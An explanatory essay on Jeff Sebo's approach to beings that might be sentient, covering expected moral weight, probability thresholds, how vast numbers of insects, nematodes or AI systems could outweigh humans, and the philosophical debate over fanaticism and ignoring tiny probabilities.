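# Jeff Sebo on weighing beings that might be sentient, and the fanaticism objection

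## How Sebo weighs a being that might be sentient

Jeff Sebo is a philosopher at New York University who writes about what humans owe to animals, AI systems and other nonhumans. He argues that a being can deserve moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient, meaning that it has conscious experiences that feel good or bad. On one approach he develops, the being's interests count in proportion to that chance. Critics object that insects, microbes or AI systems could outweigh humanity through sheer numbers, even if the chance that any of them is sentient is tiny. This objection overlaps with a wider dispute about fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, however large, some gamble with a tiny chance of a large enough good is better.

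Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. In Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), a podcast interview, Sebo describes how researchers work around it. They start with humans, identify the behaviour and anatomy that go with felt pain, and look for the same signs in other animals. For example, they check whether an animal nurses its wounds, responds to painkillers, or puts up with pain to get something else it wants. Such a sign doesn't prove that the animal feels pain, but it can "tick the probability up a little bit". The signs can also conflict. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) mentions mantids that go on mating while their partners eat them, and flies that seem to benefit from human antidepressants, and says he is very unsure about insects.

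### Standing and weight

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. In Sebo's example, I may have a duty not to destroy a painting, but only because people care about it, whereas I have a duty not to destroy you for your own sake as well as theirs.

Moral standing doesn't settle how much a being matters. A being's moral weight is how much its interests would count, relative to a human's, if it is sentient, and philosophers disagree about how to determine it. Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, so an elephant takes priority over a mouse only because it can suffer more. Shelly Kagan thinks the same amount of suffering also matters more in an elephant, because the sentience or agency that grounds moral standing comes in degrees. Suppose an elephant can suffer ten times as much as a mouse, and that on Kagan's view its suffering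 also matters twice as much. The elephant then has the moral weight of ten mice on Singer's view and twenty on Kagan's. Sebo calls Kagan's approach a kind of double counting, but his own way of handling uncertainty works with either number.

### Three principles

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three rules for treating a being that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat it as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply our subjective probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He finds precaution and expected value more plausible than incaution.

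Sebo gives two reasons to reject incaution. First, suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing, and 10% confident in a theory on which they do feel. Sebo argues that acting as if the 10% were zero seems wrong, much as it would seem wrong to kill somebody because of a moral theory that one thinks is only 90% likely to be true. Second, every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes, and has more often excluded beings who matter than included things that don't. Rejecting incaution also has a serious drawback. As Sebo says in the 2018 paper, morality then turns out to involve more cluelessness and more demandingness than we might have thought.

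The expected value principle yields the formula on which most of the later debate turns:

expected weight = probability of sentience × moral weight if sentient

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an insect has a 30% probability of being sentient and that a sentient insect would have a moral weight of 0.001, or a thousandth of a human's. The insect's expected weight is 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003, so about 3,300 such insects equal one human. Under the precautionary principle, we in effect set the probability to 1 and keep the moral weight the same, so 1,000 insects equal one human. Under the incautionary principle, we may give insects no weight, in which case no number of them equals a human.

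People often use "precaution" loosely for any concern about unlikely harms, which blurs the difference between precaution and expected value reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay that covers Sebo's latest book, separate the two with a pair of bets. Paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected value reasoning, because the expected loss is 10. Paying 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is more cautious than expected value reasoning supports, because the expected loss is only 5. Sebo's precautionary principle, read literally, goes further. It treats the loss of 500 as certain, which implies that we should pay anything up to 500 to avoid it.

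The probability in the formula can also reflect both doubt about which beings are sentient and doubt about whether sentience is what matters. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Sebo leans towards the view that sentience is the basis of moral standing, but stays open to views that base it on agency, life or relationships. Some critics doubt that one can bet on ethics in this way, because if moral claims only express a person's deepest values, there seems to be no fact to be unsure about. Sebo replied in the Examining Ethics interview that people can be unsure of their own values too, and that a bet on ethics is then a bet on what those values will turn out to be after more information and reflection.

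### Who counts, and how much

People tend to confuse the question of which beings get any consideration with the question of how much consideration those beings get. On the first question, the threshold view lets us ignore a chance of sentience below some probability; without a threshold, every chance above zero counts for something. Precaution and expected weight give different answers to the second question. The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations of answers. The table applies them to two imaginary beings, with the threshold at one in a thousand. "Full" means the weight the being would have if it were certainly sentient, which for an insect may still be very little.

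| View | Being with a 30% chance of sentience | Being with a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, precaution | Full | None |
| Threshold, expected weight | 30% of full | None |
| No threshold, precaution | Full | Full |
| No threshold, expected weight | 30% of full | One millionth of full |

None of the values in the left-hand column is zero. A threshold at this level does not exclude a being like the insect in the example above, so it does not address the worry about very large numbers of such beings. Whether any threshold is defensible is a separate dispute.

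### The argument for AI systems

Sebo applies this framework most fully in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, a 2023 paper he wrote with the philosopher Robert Long. They argue from two premises. The normative premise is that we owe a being moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it is conscious. The descriptive premise is that some AI systems will meet this condition by 2030. Together, the premises imply that we will owe consideration to some AI systems by then, and plausibly that we should start preparing now.

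They write about consciousness, meaning any subjective experience, and treat it as a stand-in for moral standing because they think the step from no experience to some experience is probably much harder than the further step to experience that feels good or bad.

They base their normative premise on how we already think about risk. Drunk driving is wrong because it carries a non-negligible risk of an accident, even though most drunk drives end without one. There may be exceptions, such as a parent with a dying child and no other way to reach a hospital, but even then the parent has to consider the risk. The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to a particle collider with a small chance of creating a black hole that swallows the planet. A conscious being can be harmed and wronged, so a being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious has a non-negligible chance of being able to be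 harmed and wronged. We therefore have a duty to consider whether our actions might harm or wrong it. Accepting this duty means treating the being as having moral standing, whether or not it does.

The collider example also illustrates the two questions above. Suppose one collider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the planet and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance. On the precautionary view, we assume disaster in both cases and ask whether the benefits outweigh it. On the expected value view, we give the possible disaster ten times as much weight for the second collider as for the first. If a collider has only a one-in-a-quintillion chance of disaster, we can ignore that risk on the threshold view but not on the no-threshold view. Sebo and Long don't need to settle either dispute, because they assume only that non-negligible risks deserve some weight.

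They then set a deliberately high threshold for "non-negligible" of 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The philosophers whose proposals they cite generally put it between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion, and their own preferred threshold is much lower than 0.1%. A high threshold lets in fewer beings, so a sceptic cannot accuse them of choosing one that favours their conclusion. The threshold also applies to particular actions. If a being has a one-in-forty chance of moral standing, and an action has a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it does, the combined chance is one in sixteen hundred. Someone with a threshold of one in a thousand may ignore that risk, but only after checking that it falls below the threshold.

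The descriptive premise rests on a survey of conditions that theorists have proposed as necessary for consciousness. For each condition, Sebo and Long assign a probability that it is necessary and a probability that no AI system will meet it by 2030. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the condition rules out conscious AI by that date. The last column below subtracts this chance from 100% to make the final step easier to follow.

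| Proposed condition | Necessary | Not met by 2030 | Necessary and not met | Not in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological substrate or function | 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Embodiment | 70% | 10% | 7% | 93% |
| Grounded perception (perceiving objects in an environment) | 70% | 10% | 7% | 93% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 49% | 51% |
| Agency | 70% | 70% | 49% | 51% |
| Global workspace (broadcasting information across the whole system) | 70% | 70% | 49% | 51% |
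| Higher-order representation (representing one's own mental states) | 70% | 70% | 49% | 51% |
| Recurrent processing (feedback loops) | 70% | 80% | 56% | 44% |
| Attention schema (modelling and controlling one's own attention) | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| X factor (anything the survey missed) | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.105%, or about one in a thousand. The inputs are more sceptical than the pair's own views, because the exercise is meant to show how sceptical a person can be and still reach the threshold. The pair think it very likely that consciousness does not require a carbon-based substrate, and at best a toss-up whether it requires functions that only living tissue can now perform, but the table makes a biological requirement of this kind 80% likely and impossible for AI to meet.

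The result only just reaches one in a thousand. Raising the 80% in the top row to 81% puts it slightly below that threshold, and raising it to 99.5%, as a convinced believer in biological consciousness might, reduces it to roughly one in 38,000. So the table alone cannot refute a confident sceptic. That requires a further claim, which Sebo and Long defend, that such confidence is unreasonable while the science of consciousness is so unsettled. They cite a survey of a professional association for consciousness researchers in which 67.1% of respondents thought that machines "definitely" or "probably" could be conscious in future. They also think there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that some very undemanding condition, such as processing information, is sufficient for consciousness and within reach of AI systems.

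The multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent, which the authors call very likely false. Meeting one condition could make another harder to meet, and then the true figure would be lower. But they expect that meeting one would make another easier to meet at least as often, and they note that the human brain meets all of them at once. If the four conditions at 51% were either all met or all unmet, the result would be nearly 0.8% instead of 0.1%. Without any assumption about how the conditions are related, the same inputs are consistent with any result from zero to 20%.

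### Mistaking objects for subjects

Sebo and Long's argument guards against false negatives, in which we treat a subject as an object. They themselves raise the objection that false positives, in which we treat an object as a subject, also do harm, because we might sacrifice creatures that feel for the sake of things that do not. Invertebrates already outnumber vertebrates, and digital minds may one day outnumber biological ones, so if we set priorities by number, we may end up putting invertebrates and digital minds first. AI poses a further danger, since protecting humans may require more control over AI systems while protecting AI systems may require less.

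Part of their reply is that false negatives may be both more likely and worse than false positives. Humans have a strong incentive to see other beings as objects, because it lets us exploit them, and treating a sentient being as an object generally does more harm than the reverse. This is the weaker part of the reply. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who press the point mainly against the philosopher Jonathan Birch's version of the argument, observe that how common and how harmful each error is depends on the science in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour, a case where it is hard to say which choice is the cautious one.

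Sebo also replies that we can balance our concern for different beings. We can set a threshold so that not everything receives moral consideration. We can look for policies that are good for humans, animals and AI systems together, and remember that people have a right to look after themselves and limits on what they can sustain. We can also weight each being by its probability of consciousness and its capacity for welfare, so that a human counts for more than an insect or a chatbot to the extent that the human is more likely to be conscious or can have more welfare.

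That last suggestion protects humans less than it seems to. In the insect example, a jar of 2,000 insects outweighs a person under precaution but not under expected weight. However, the discount for uncertainty only raises the number of insects needed to match one person from 1,000 to about 3,300. The discount on each insect stays fixed as the number of insects rises, so enough insects would still outweigh a person. The multiplication that Sebo and Long offer as a safeguard also leads to swamping, where a very large population of beings with little weight each outweighs all other concerns.

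### What *The Moral Circle* commits to

Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) grew out of the 2018 paper. He states its central claim in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024): a being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering should get "at least some moral consideration" in decisions that affect it. He thinks that all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet that threshold. He explicitly leaves open whether a being with a one-in-a-million chance merits consideration, and whether beings that are more likely to matter merit more consideration. This minimum is compatible with all four rows of the first table.

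Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also read the book as neutral between precaution and expected weight, but they notice that its chapter titles lean towards precaution. One is "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, Sebo's short summary of the book for general readers, opens with nearly the same sentence. The reviewers doubt that he means it literally, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will happen, and because some possible harms exclude each other. For example, a victim cannot both die now and be in pain later.

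The titles and the neutrality can be read as consistent. Sebo says he calls his framework precautionary because it secures minimal consideration for every being with a realistic chance of mattering. In this sense, to "assume you matter" is to include you in the deliberation, without yet settling how much weight you get. In his earlier chapter, he went a little further and recommended giving priority to beings who are more likely to matter, all else equal, which suits expected weight better than precaution. He holds back from that recommendation in the book, and describes the book's position on who merits consideration as "still moderate relative to my own views".

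## How large numbers of insects or AI systems come to outweigh humans

The problem of large numbers resembles an older puzzle about future generations, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Sebo (2023) illustrates the puzzle in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. Suppose we can bring about either one million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose the two million, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each are better still, and eight million with 999,997 are better than that. If we keep going, we eventually reach an enormous population in which everyone has a single unit of pleasure. Many people who accept the first step deny that we should choose this last population over the million very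 happy people.

The steps make the conclusion hard to reject, but it rests on simple arithmetic. The original million people have a trillion units of pleasure in total, so any population of more than a trillion people with one unit each has a larger total.

The rebugnant conclusion makes the same comparison across species. A small human population has high average welfare, while a vast ant population has low but positive average welfare and more pleasure in total. The conclusion is that if we had to choose, we should bring about the ants, all else equal. Sebo describes how a similar choice could arise, though he doesn't claim that we face it now. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change might produce a world with more animals and more total welfare, but less welfare on average. The welfare of those small animals would count for or against climate change depending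 on whether their lives were good or bad, and in either case the effects on them could matter more than the effects on us.

### The premises and the ways out

Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism in this paper to keep a complicated subject simple, and says that he doesn't reject other moral theories. The argument has four premises:

1. Pleasure and pain are comparable across species.
2. Welfare adds up across individuals.
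3. An outcome with more total welfare is better.
4. We ought to choose the better outcome.

Someone who rejects hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, may deny that an ant's well-being is comparable with a human's. Sebo cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard for this option. But if the two can't be compared at all, we also can't make the ordinary judgement that a person's agony is worse than an ant's.

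Other philosophers accept the comparison but limit how small claims add up. On their view, no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death, because a small claim never counts against a very large one. Sebo mentions the literature on aggregation only in a footnote, but limiting aggregation may be the most direct way to stop insects from outweighing humans. If an insect has a millionth of a human's stake, then on this view no number of insects would outweigh a person's life. Limits on aggregation help less with AI systems, because an AI system that could suffer as much as a human would have a large claim, and there might be trillions of such systems. If we shrink each claim to reflect the chance that the system feels nothing, then a person facing a 1% risk of death has a small claim too, yet we normally think it very important to protect a million people from that risk.

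We could also judge outcomes by average welfare instead of total welfare. This blocks the rebugnant conclusion, because the ants have less welfare on average. But it gives insects already alive the same priority as the total view does, because when the population size is fixed, whatever raises total welfare also raises the average. Humans also might not have the highest average. Sebo has since described a world with many insects and a few advanced AI systems, in which the insects have the most welfare in total, the AI systems have the most on average, and humans are in between, so neither view favours humans.

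Finally, we could deny that we must always bring about the best outcome. We could then favour humans without doing wrong, but the ant world would still be better, which is what many people find hard to believe.

Sebo would rather accept the conclusion than give up these features of utilitarianism. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that self-interest, bias towards our own species and difficulty grasping large numbers would make this conclusion seem implausible even if it were true. This gives us reason to trust our intuition less, but doesn't support the argument's premises.

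He also argues that the problem isn't limited to utilitarianism, because any theory with a duty to help others, or a duty not to harm them, has to cover cases where we can help or spare either a few large animals or a great many small ones. As Sebo put it in *Moral Circle Explosion*, giving some consideration to quintillions of beings has "revisionary implications for many moral theories". The question does arise for other theories, but they can imply a different answer, since a theory can include a duty to help without adding up everyone's welfare. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong identify a different problem for theories that rank humans above other animals because of our rationality or emotional depth. If those qualities justify our priority over ants, future AI systems with more of them could have priority over us.

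### The arithmetic

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong supply the numbers for insects. About 10¹⁹ insects, or ten quintillion, are alive, which is more than a billion for every human. Suppose that insects have a 10% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of a human's moral weight. Then

10¹⁹ × 10% × one millionth = 10¹²

The insects together count for as much as a trillion humans. There are about eight billion humans, so the insects outweigh them by 125 to 1. The reviewers picture a citizens' panel that allots seats by expected weight, where insects would have about a hundred seats for every seat humans have.

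The 10% is the probability that insects in general are sentient, not the share of insects that are. If either all insects are sentient or none are, there is a 90% chance that they count for nothing and a 10% chance that together they count as much as ten trillion humans.

The same review essay describes a hypothetical planet covered in server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy AI minds. If each mind would have a human's moral weight, their total expected weight is 1% of a hundred trillion, or that of a trillion humans. This equals the expected weight of all the insects, though the AI population is far smaller. If each mind would have only a thousandth of a human's weight, the total falls to that of a billion humans, which is less than humanity's.

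Sebo thinks that the real test for utilitarians is a being with about a one in a hundred million chance of sentience. He suggests nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each, as a good candidate for a being with a very low chance. He cites an informal estimate that the Earth's animals have between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, split roughly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, or possibly mostly in nematodes. If nematodes have a third of the lower figure, there are about 10²⁰ of them. Multiplying by one in a hundred million gives an expected trillion sentient nematodes. They would therefore outweigh humanity if each, when sentient, had more than 1/125 of a human's moral weight.

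That is a lot for a worm with 300 neurons. With the millionth we used for insects, the nematodes would count for only a million humans, and it would take 8,000 times as many to match humanity. But as long as neither the probability nor the weight is zero, a large enough population would still outweigh humanity. Sebo calls this implication Pascal's bugging. He also imagines choosing between some number of future mammals, a quintillion times as many insects, and a septillion times as many microbes. There would be a million microbes for every insect, so the microbes would outweigh the insects if each had more than a millionth of an insect's expected weight.

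The name refers to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Sebo's version, a mugger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You don't believe it, so the mugger promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your doubts, then on standard expected value reasoning you should eventually pay. The same reasoning can favor a tiny chance of creating a huge number of happy people in the distant future. Those people would certainly be sentient, but they will almost certainly never exist. The mathematics is the same for the microbes, which certainly exist but are almost certainly not sentient.

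### Where the probabilities come from

In Vox's *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), the interviewer quoted Sebo's estimate of the probability that insects are sentient as 20–40%, and he didn't dispute it. Besides signs of pain, he mentioned that bumblebees play with wooden balls, which suggests that they may feel joy. With a probability of 30% and the same weight of one millionth, insects together count for three trillion humans, or 375 times the human population.

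The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Digital Consciousness Model to estimate how likely AI systems are to be conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used about 200 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, and asked experts how likely the language models of 2024 were to have most of them. They gave every system a starting probability of one in six, then calculated how far the answers should raise or lower it on each of 13 views about what consciousness is. The average across the views, with more weight for those that experts found more plausible, was 8% for the language models, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

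Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting probability. They found the evidence a little under half as likely if the models are conscious as if they are not. With a starting probability of one half, the same evidence would give roughly 30%. They also had only two completed surveys for chickens and one each for humans and ELIZA, and the language models they assessed are now two years old. Even if the 8% were reliable, a conscious system might have little or no capacity to feel good or bad, so nobody can use the figure in the expected weight formula without a separate guess about weight.

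Estimates for nematodes are weaker still. An earlier Rethink Priorities project put the probability that they are sentient at 6.8%, a figure its staff have since disavowed. One staff member explained that the figure came largely from an off-the-cuff decision to read "probably not sentient" as a probability of 10–35%, while the other contributors had put the chance below 1% or 2%. This staff member now thinks the true figure is much closer to zero. Others think 6.8% is too low. Nematodes can learn by association, morphine changes how quickly they react to heat, and hungry ones will cross a noxious area to reach food.

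### Why the guess about weight can matter more

If we learned for certain that a being with a 10% chance of sentience was sentient, its expected weight would rise only tenfold, but guesses about how much weight to give it if it is sentient can differ by a factor of billions.

Suppose moral weight depends on how many neurons an animal has compared with a human's 86 billion. The weight might fall in proportion to the number of neurons, or more slowly or quickly than that. The table applies four such rules to a hundred quintillion nematodes. The last two columns give the nematodes' combined expected weight, measured in humans, for comparison with the world's eight billion people.

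| How weight depends on neurons | Weight of one sentient nematode | Total at 6.8% | Total at one in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 6.8 quintillion | 1 trillion |
| With the square root | 1 in 17,000 | 400 trillion | 59 million |
| In proportion | 1 in 290 million | 24 billion | 3,500 |
| With the square | 1 in 82 quadrillion | 83 | Almost 0 |

If a being's weight is proportional to the square of its neuron count, nematodes hardly matter even with a 6.8% chance of sentience, but if weight doesn't depend on neurons at all, they outweigh humans even with a chance of one in a hundred million. Insects and their relatives can outweigh humans even if weight is directly proportional to neuron count. If small land arthropods have a third of the lower estimate of the Earth's neurons, they have nearly 50 times as many as all humans together. With a 30% chance of sentience,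 they would outweigh humans by about 15 to 1.

Researchers disagree about which rule is right partly because they disagree about what pain is. If pain is something like a physical quantity, a smaller brain probably produces less of it. If its intensity depends on how strongly it grabs an animal's attention, a small brain makes it less likely that the animal feels anything, but doesn't show that any pain would be faint. When we average the two kinds of view, the one that gives small animals more weight dominates, so the result isn't a neutral compromise. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book from the Rethink Priorities project, gives 10% credence to the view that all sentient animals have the same welfare capacity, so each sentient animal's average capacity is at least a tenth of a human's. The project's researchers don't think their method suits nematodes. If we applied that tenth to nematodes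 anyway, with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sentience, they would together count for a hundred billion humans, which would be a case of Pascal's bugging with animals that already exist.

Even two ants could outweigh a human if all beings with moral standing have an equal stake in life, their welfare adds up, and ants have moral standing. Sebo's *The Moral Circle* treats each of these ideas as possibly correct. In their review of the book, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that together the ideas imply that we should steer a runaway trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants. They caution that even if each idea has a real chance of being true, the combination may not.

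### The dispute over soil animals

In 2025, swamping became a practical problem for people who evaluate charities. Several animal charity evaluators and funders were using Rethink Priorities' estimates of welfare capacity to compare projects. A critic extended the estimates to soil nematodes, mites and springtails, and argued that the effects on these animals dominate the total for the vast majority of projects.

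The link is land use, because growing more food turns wild land into cropland, which in the critic's view leaves fewer soil animals. The critic's best guess was that these animals have bad lives, which would make it better to have fewer of them. On these assumptions, campaigns to free hens from cages would benefit soil animals 28 times as much as they benefit chickens. The charities for helping people that are recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit humans, because the people they save need food. Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet in January, came out as harmful because its estimated harm to soil nematodes was about 3,600 times its benefit to farmed animals.

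The critic gave only a 58.7% probability that the projects said to help nematodes actually help them. If nematodes have good lives, having fewer of them is a loss, and the supposed benefits are harms. The verdict on a charity for hens would therefore depend mostly on a judgment about nematodes that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Rethink Priorities' researchers replied that they built their models for animals with good evidence of sentience, and that nobody should extend them to animals as simple as nematodes. The critic asked why the method should then cover silkworms, whose estimated probability of sentience was 8.2%, hardly more than the 6.8% for nematodes. The researchers answered that they had included young insects to see what the models would imply, and that the later book covers fewer species. They also said that people can use the estimates without maximizing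 expected value, and that many users probably follow some rule that keeps tiny probabilities of huge stakes from dictating their decisions.

Swamping can occur even without the 6.8% figure. To show that their method doesn't always produce high numbers, the researchers gave an example in which a nematode has a 0.5% chance of sentience. Its expected weight came to about 0.00027 of a human's. At that weight, a hundred quintillion nematodes would count for as much as 27 quadrillion humans, more than three million times the human population. To avoid that result, we need a much lower weight, a probability low enough to ignore, or a reason not to multiply.

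A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would not stop insects from taking priority over humans. If Sebo's estimate is right, insects are about as likely to be sentient as a die is to land on five or six, and people don't ignore risks of that size in ordinary life. Insects outweigh us because there are so many of them. If scientists proved that insects are sentient, the problem would get worse, because their total in the example above would rise from three trillion humans to ten trillion. The rule can only help with Pascal's bugging, where the microbes almost certainly feel nothing and take priority only if we count the tiny chance that they do.

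## Whether tiny probabilities of sentience may be ignored

To ignore a microbe's tiny chance of sentience, we need a reason to ignore tiny chances in general, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) starts from a choice between two ways to give away $2,000. We can buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives run on an exotic form of matter in the far future. Expected value reasoning favours the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

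Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism doesn't need infinite value. Take any sure good, however large, and call its value v. Take any probability above zero, however small, and call it ε. Fanaticism is the view that there is always some finite value V, large enough that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds the equivalent claim about harm, that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. This version matters more for suffering animals.

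If value has no upper limit, expected value reasoning leads to fanaticism, because a large enough possible gain can outweigh any certain one, however unlikely the larger gain is. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a trillion people has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 people for certain.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in 2009, makes the same point with money. One reply to the mugger is that we should believe a promise less as the promised sum grows. If our belief falls as fast as the sum rises, paying never becomes worthwhile. In Sebo's Pascal's bugging, the beings certainly exist and only their sentience is in doubt. The reply works less well there, because finding more microbes in the soil doesn't make any of them less likely to be sentient.

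### The chain of trades

The main argument for fanaticism relies on a series of trades. In a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and you accept again, because ten times as many years seem well worth a 0.1% cut in the probability. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for a number of years with 50,001 digits, but it has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

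Each ticket seemed better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. We can accept this, which is more or less fanaticism, deny transitivity, or say that somewhere in the series a tiny loss of probability outweighs any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call the third option timidity. The threshold view is a form of timidity, since on that view no prize can make up for a drop in probability below the threshold.

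We can construct the same series with animals. Suppose we can relieve the pain of a thousand animals that are certainly sentient, or of ten thousand animals of another kind that are 99.9% likely to be. Most people who care about animals would help the ten thousand. If we repeatedly move to a kind that is slightly less likely to be sentient and ten times as numerous, we eventually reach something like microbes. Real species don't form such a smooth series, but the argument depends only on our making the same choice in each imagined case.

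Wilkinson concedes that we could reject one of the trades, and that doing so may seem less odd than fanaticism. He puts more weight on what else we would have to accept if we did. One way to reject a trade is to say that there is a ceiling on how good the world can be. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if wonderful things long ago in remote galaxies had brought the universe close to that ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. They argue that every timid view makes our choices depend on remote events in some such way.

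### The case for ignoring tiny chances

Many people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust the intuition, but they only show that people are wrong to ignore chances of around 1%, not that we have to act on a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

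The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

Defenders of expected value reasoning often point out that if we face the same gamble often enough, our average winnings will approach its expected value. Part of Monton's reply is that we live only once, and not for long, so someone who bets on tiny chances will probably die before winning. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when we choose for ourselves, but less when we make moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people. If they all take such gambles, some will pay off.

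Wilkinson's reply works only if the gambles are largely independent of each other. Bets on microbes are not, because if microbes feel nothing, everyone who gives something up for them loses the bet, however many people do it. Monton's argument is therefore stronger against Pascal's bugging than against the moral gambles Wilkinson has in mind.

Even if we may ignore some chances of sentience, we still need to know which ones. The proposed thresholds that Sebo and Long take from Monton range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion, a factor of a trillion. If a nematode has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being sentient, we could ignore that chance under the highest threshold but not the lowest, so philosophers who accept a threshold can still disagree about nematodes. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people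 routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, which counts against the higher thresholds.

We might want the threshold to depend on the stakes, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of stubbing a toe seems negligible and the same chance of destroying the world does not. Sebo and Long, again following Monton, reply that we already account for the stakes when we estimate how bad the harm would be. The small risk of stubbing a toe may not make it worth walking around the couch, but it is still a reason to choose another path that is just as short.

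### What the threshold applies to

Whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how we describe it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of a one-in-a-hundred risk of existential catastrophe per century, which is also a risk of about one in five billion per minute. If we ignore risks below one in a million, we may ignore this one when we measure it per minute but not when we measure it per century. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable possibilities will depend on how we divide them up.

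We could apply the threshold to a single being, an action or a whole population. In Sebo and Long's example, a being has a one-in-forty chance of having moral standing, and an action has a one-in-forty chance of harming it. The chance that the action harms a being with moral standing is then one in 1,600, which is below a threshold of one in a thousand. But if the action puts two such beings at risk independently, the chance that it harms at least one with moral standing is about one in 800, which is above the threshold. A company that runs a million copies of an AI system could therefore keep every risk below the threshold by assessing one copy at a time.

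Assessing a whole population raises another problem, because its members' chances of sentience may be linked. Suppose there are a million beings, each with a 0.1% chance of sentience. If the chances are independent, almost certainly about a thousand are sentient, and the probability that none is sentient is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. If instead either all of them are sentient or none is, there is a 99.9% chance that none is and a 0.1% chance that all are. The expected number of sentient beings is 1,000 in both cases, so the population has the same expected weight.

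Suppose our threshold is 1%. If we apply it to each being, we ignore the whole population, even when the chances are independent and about a thousand of its members almost certainly feel pain. If we apply it to the chance that at least one of the beings is sentient, we count the population when the chances are independent, but not when the beings must be either all sentient or all not sentient. The second rule seems better, but it means that a being's own chance of sentience isn't enough to decide whether it counts.

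In practice, one being's chance of sentience is often closely linked to another's. Two nematodes of the same species have very similar nervous systems, and copies of an AI model run the same computations, so it would be surprising if one were sentient and the other wasn't. The chances for different species may be more independent if sentience evolved more than once. If five species each have a 10% chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one is sentient is 41% if the chances are independent, but only 10% if either all five are sentient or none are.

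We also can't ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Suppose each of a billion beings has an independent 0.1% chance of being sentient. It is almost certain that about a million of them are sentient, but no exact number of sentient beings has a probability above about one in 2,500. A threshold of one in a thousand would therefore rule out every possible outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. We ignore an outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. Even then, we let the outcome break ties. With a billion beings whose chances of sentience are independent, we would count the million or so that are probably sentient. If microbes have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being sentient, and either all of them are or none are, we would ignore that possibility unless our options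 were otherwise equally good.

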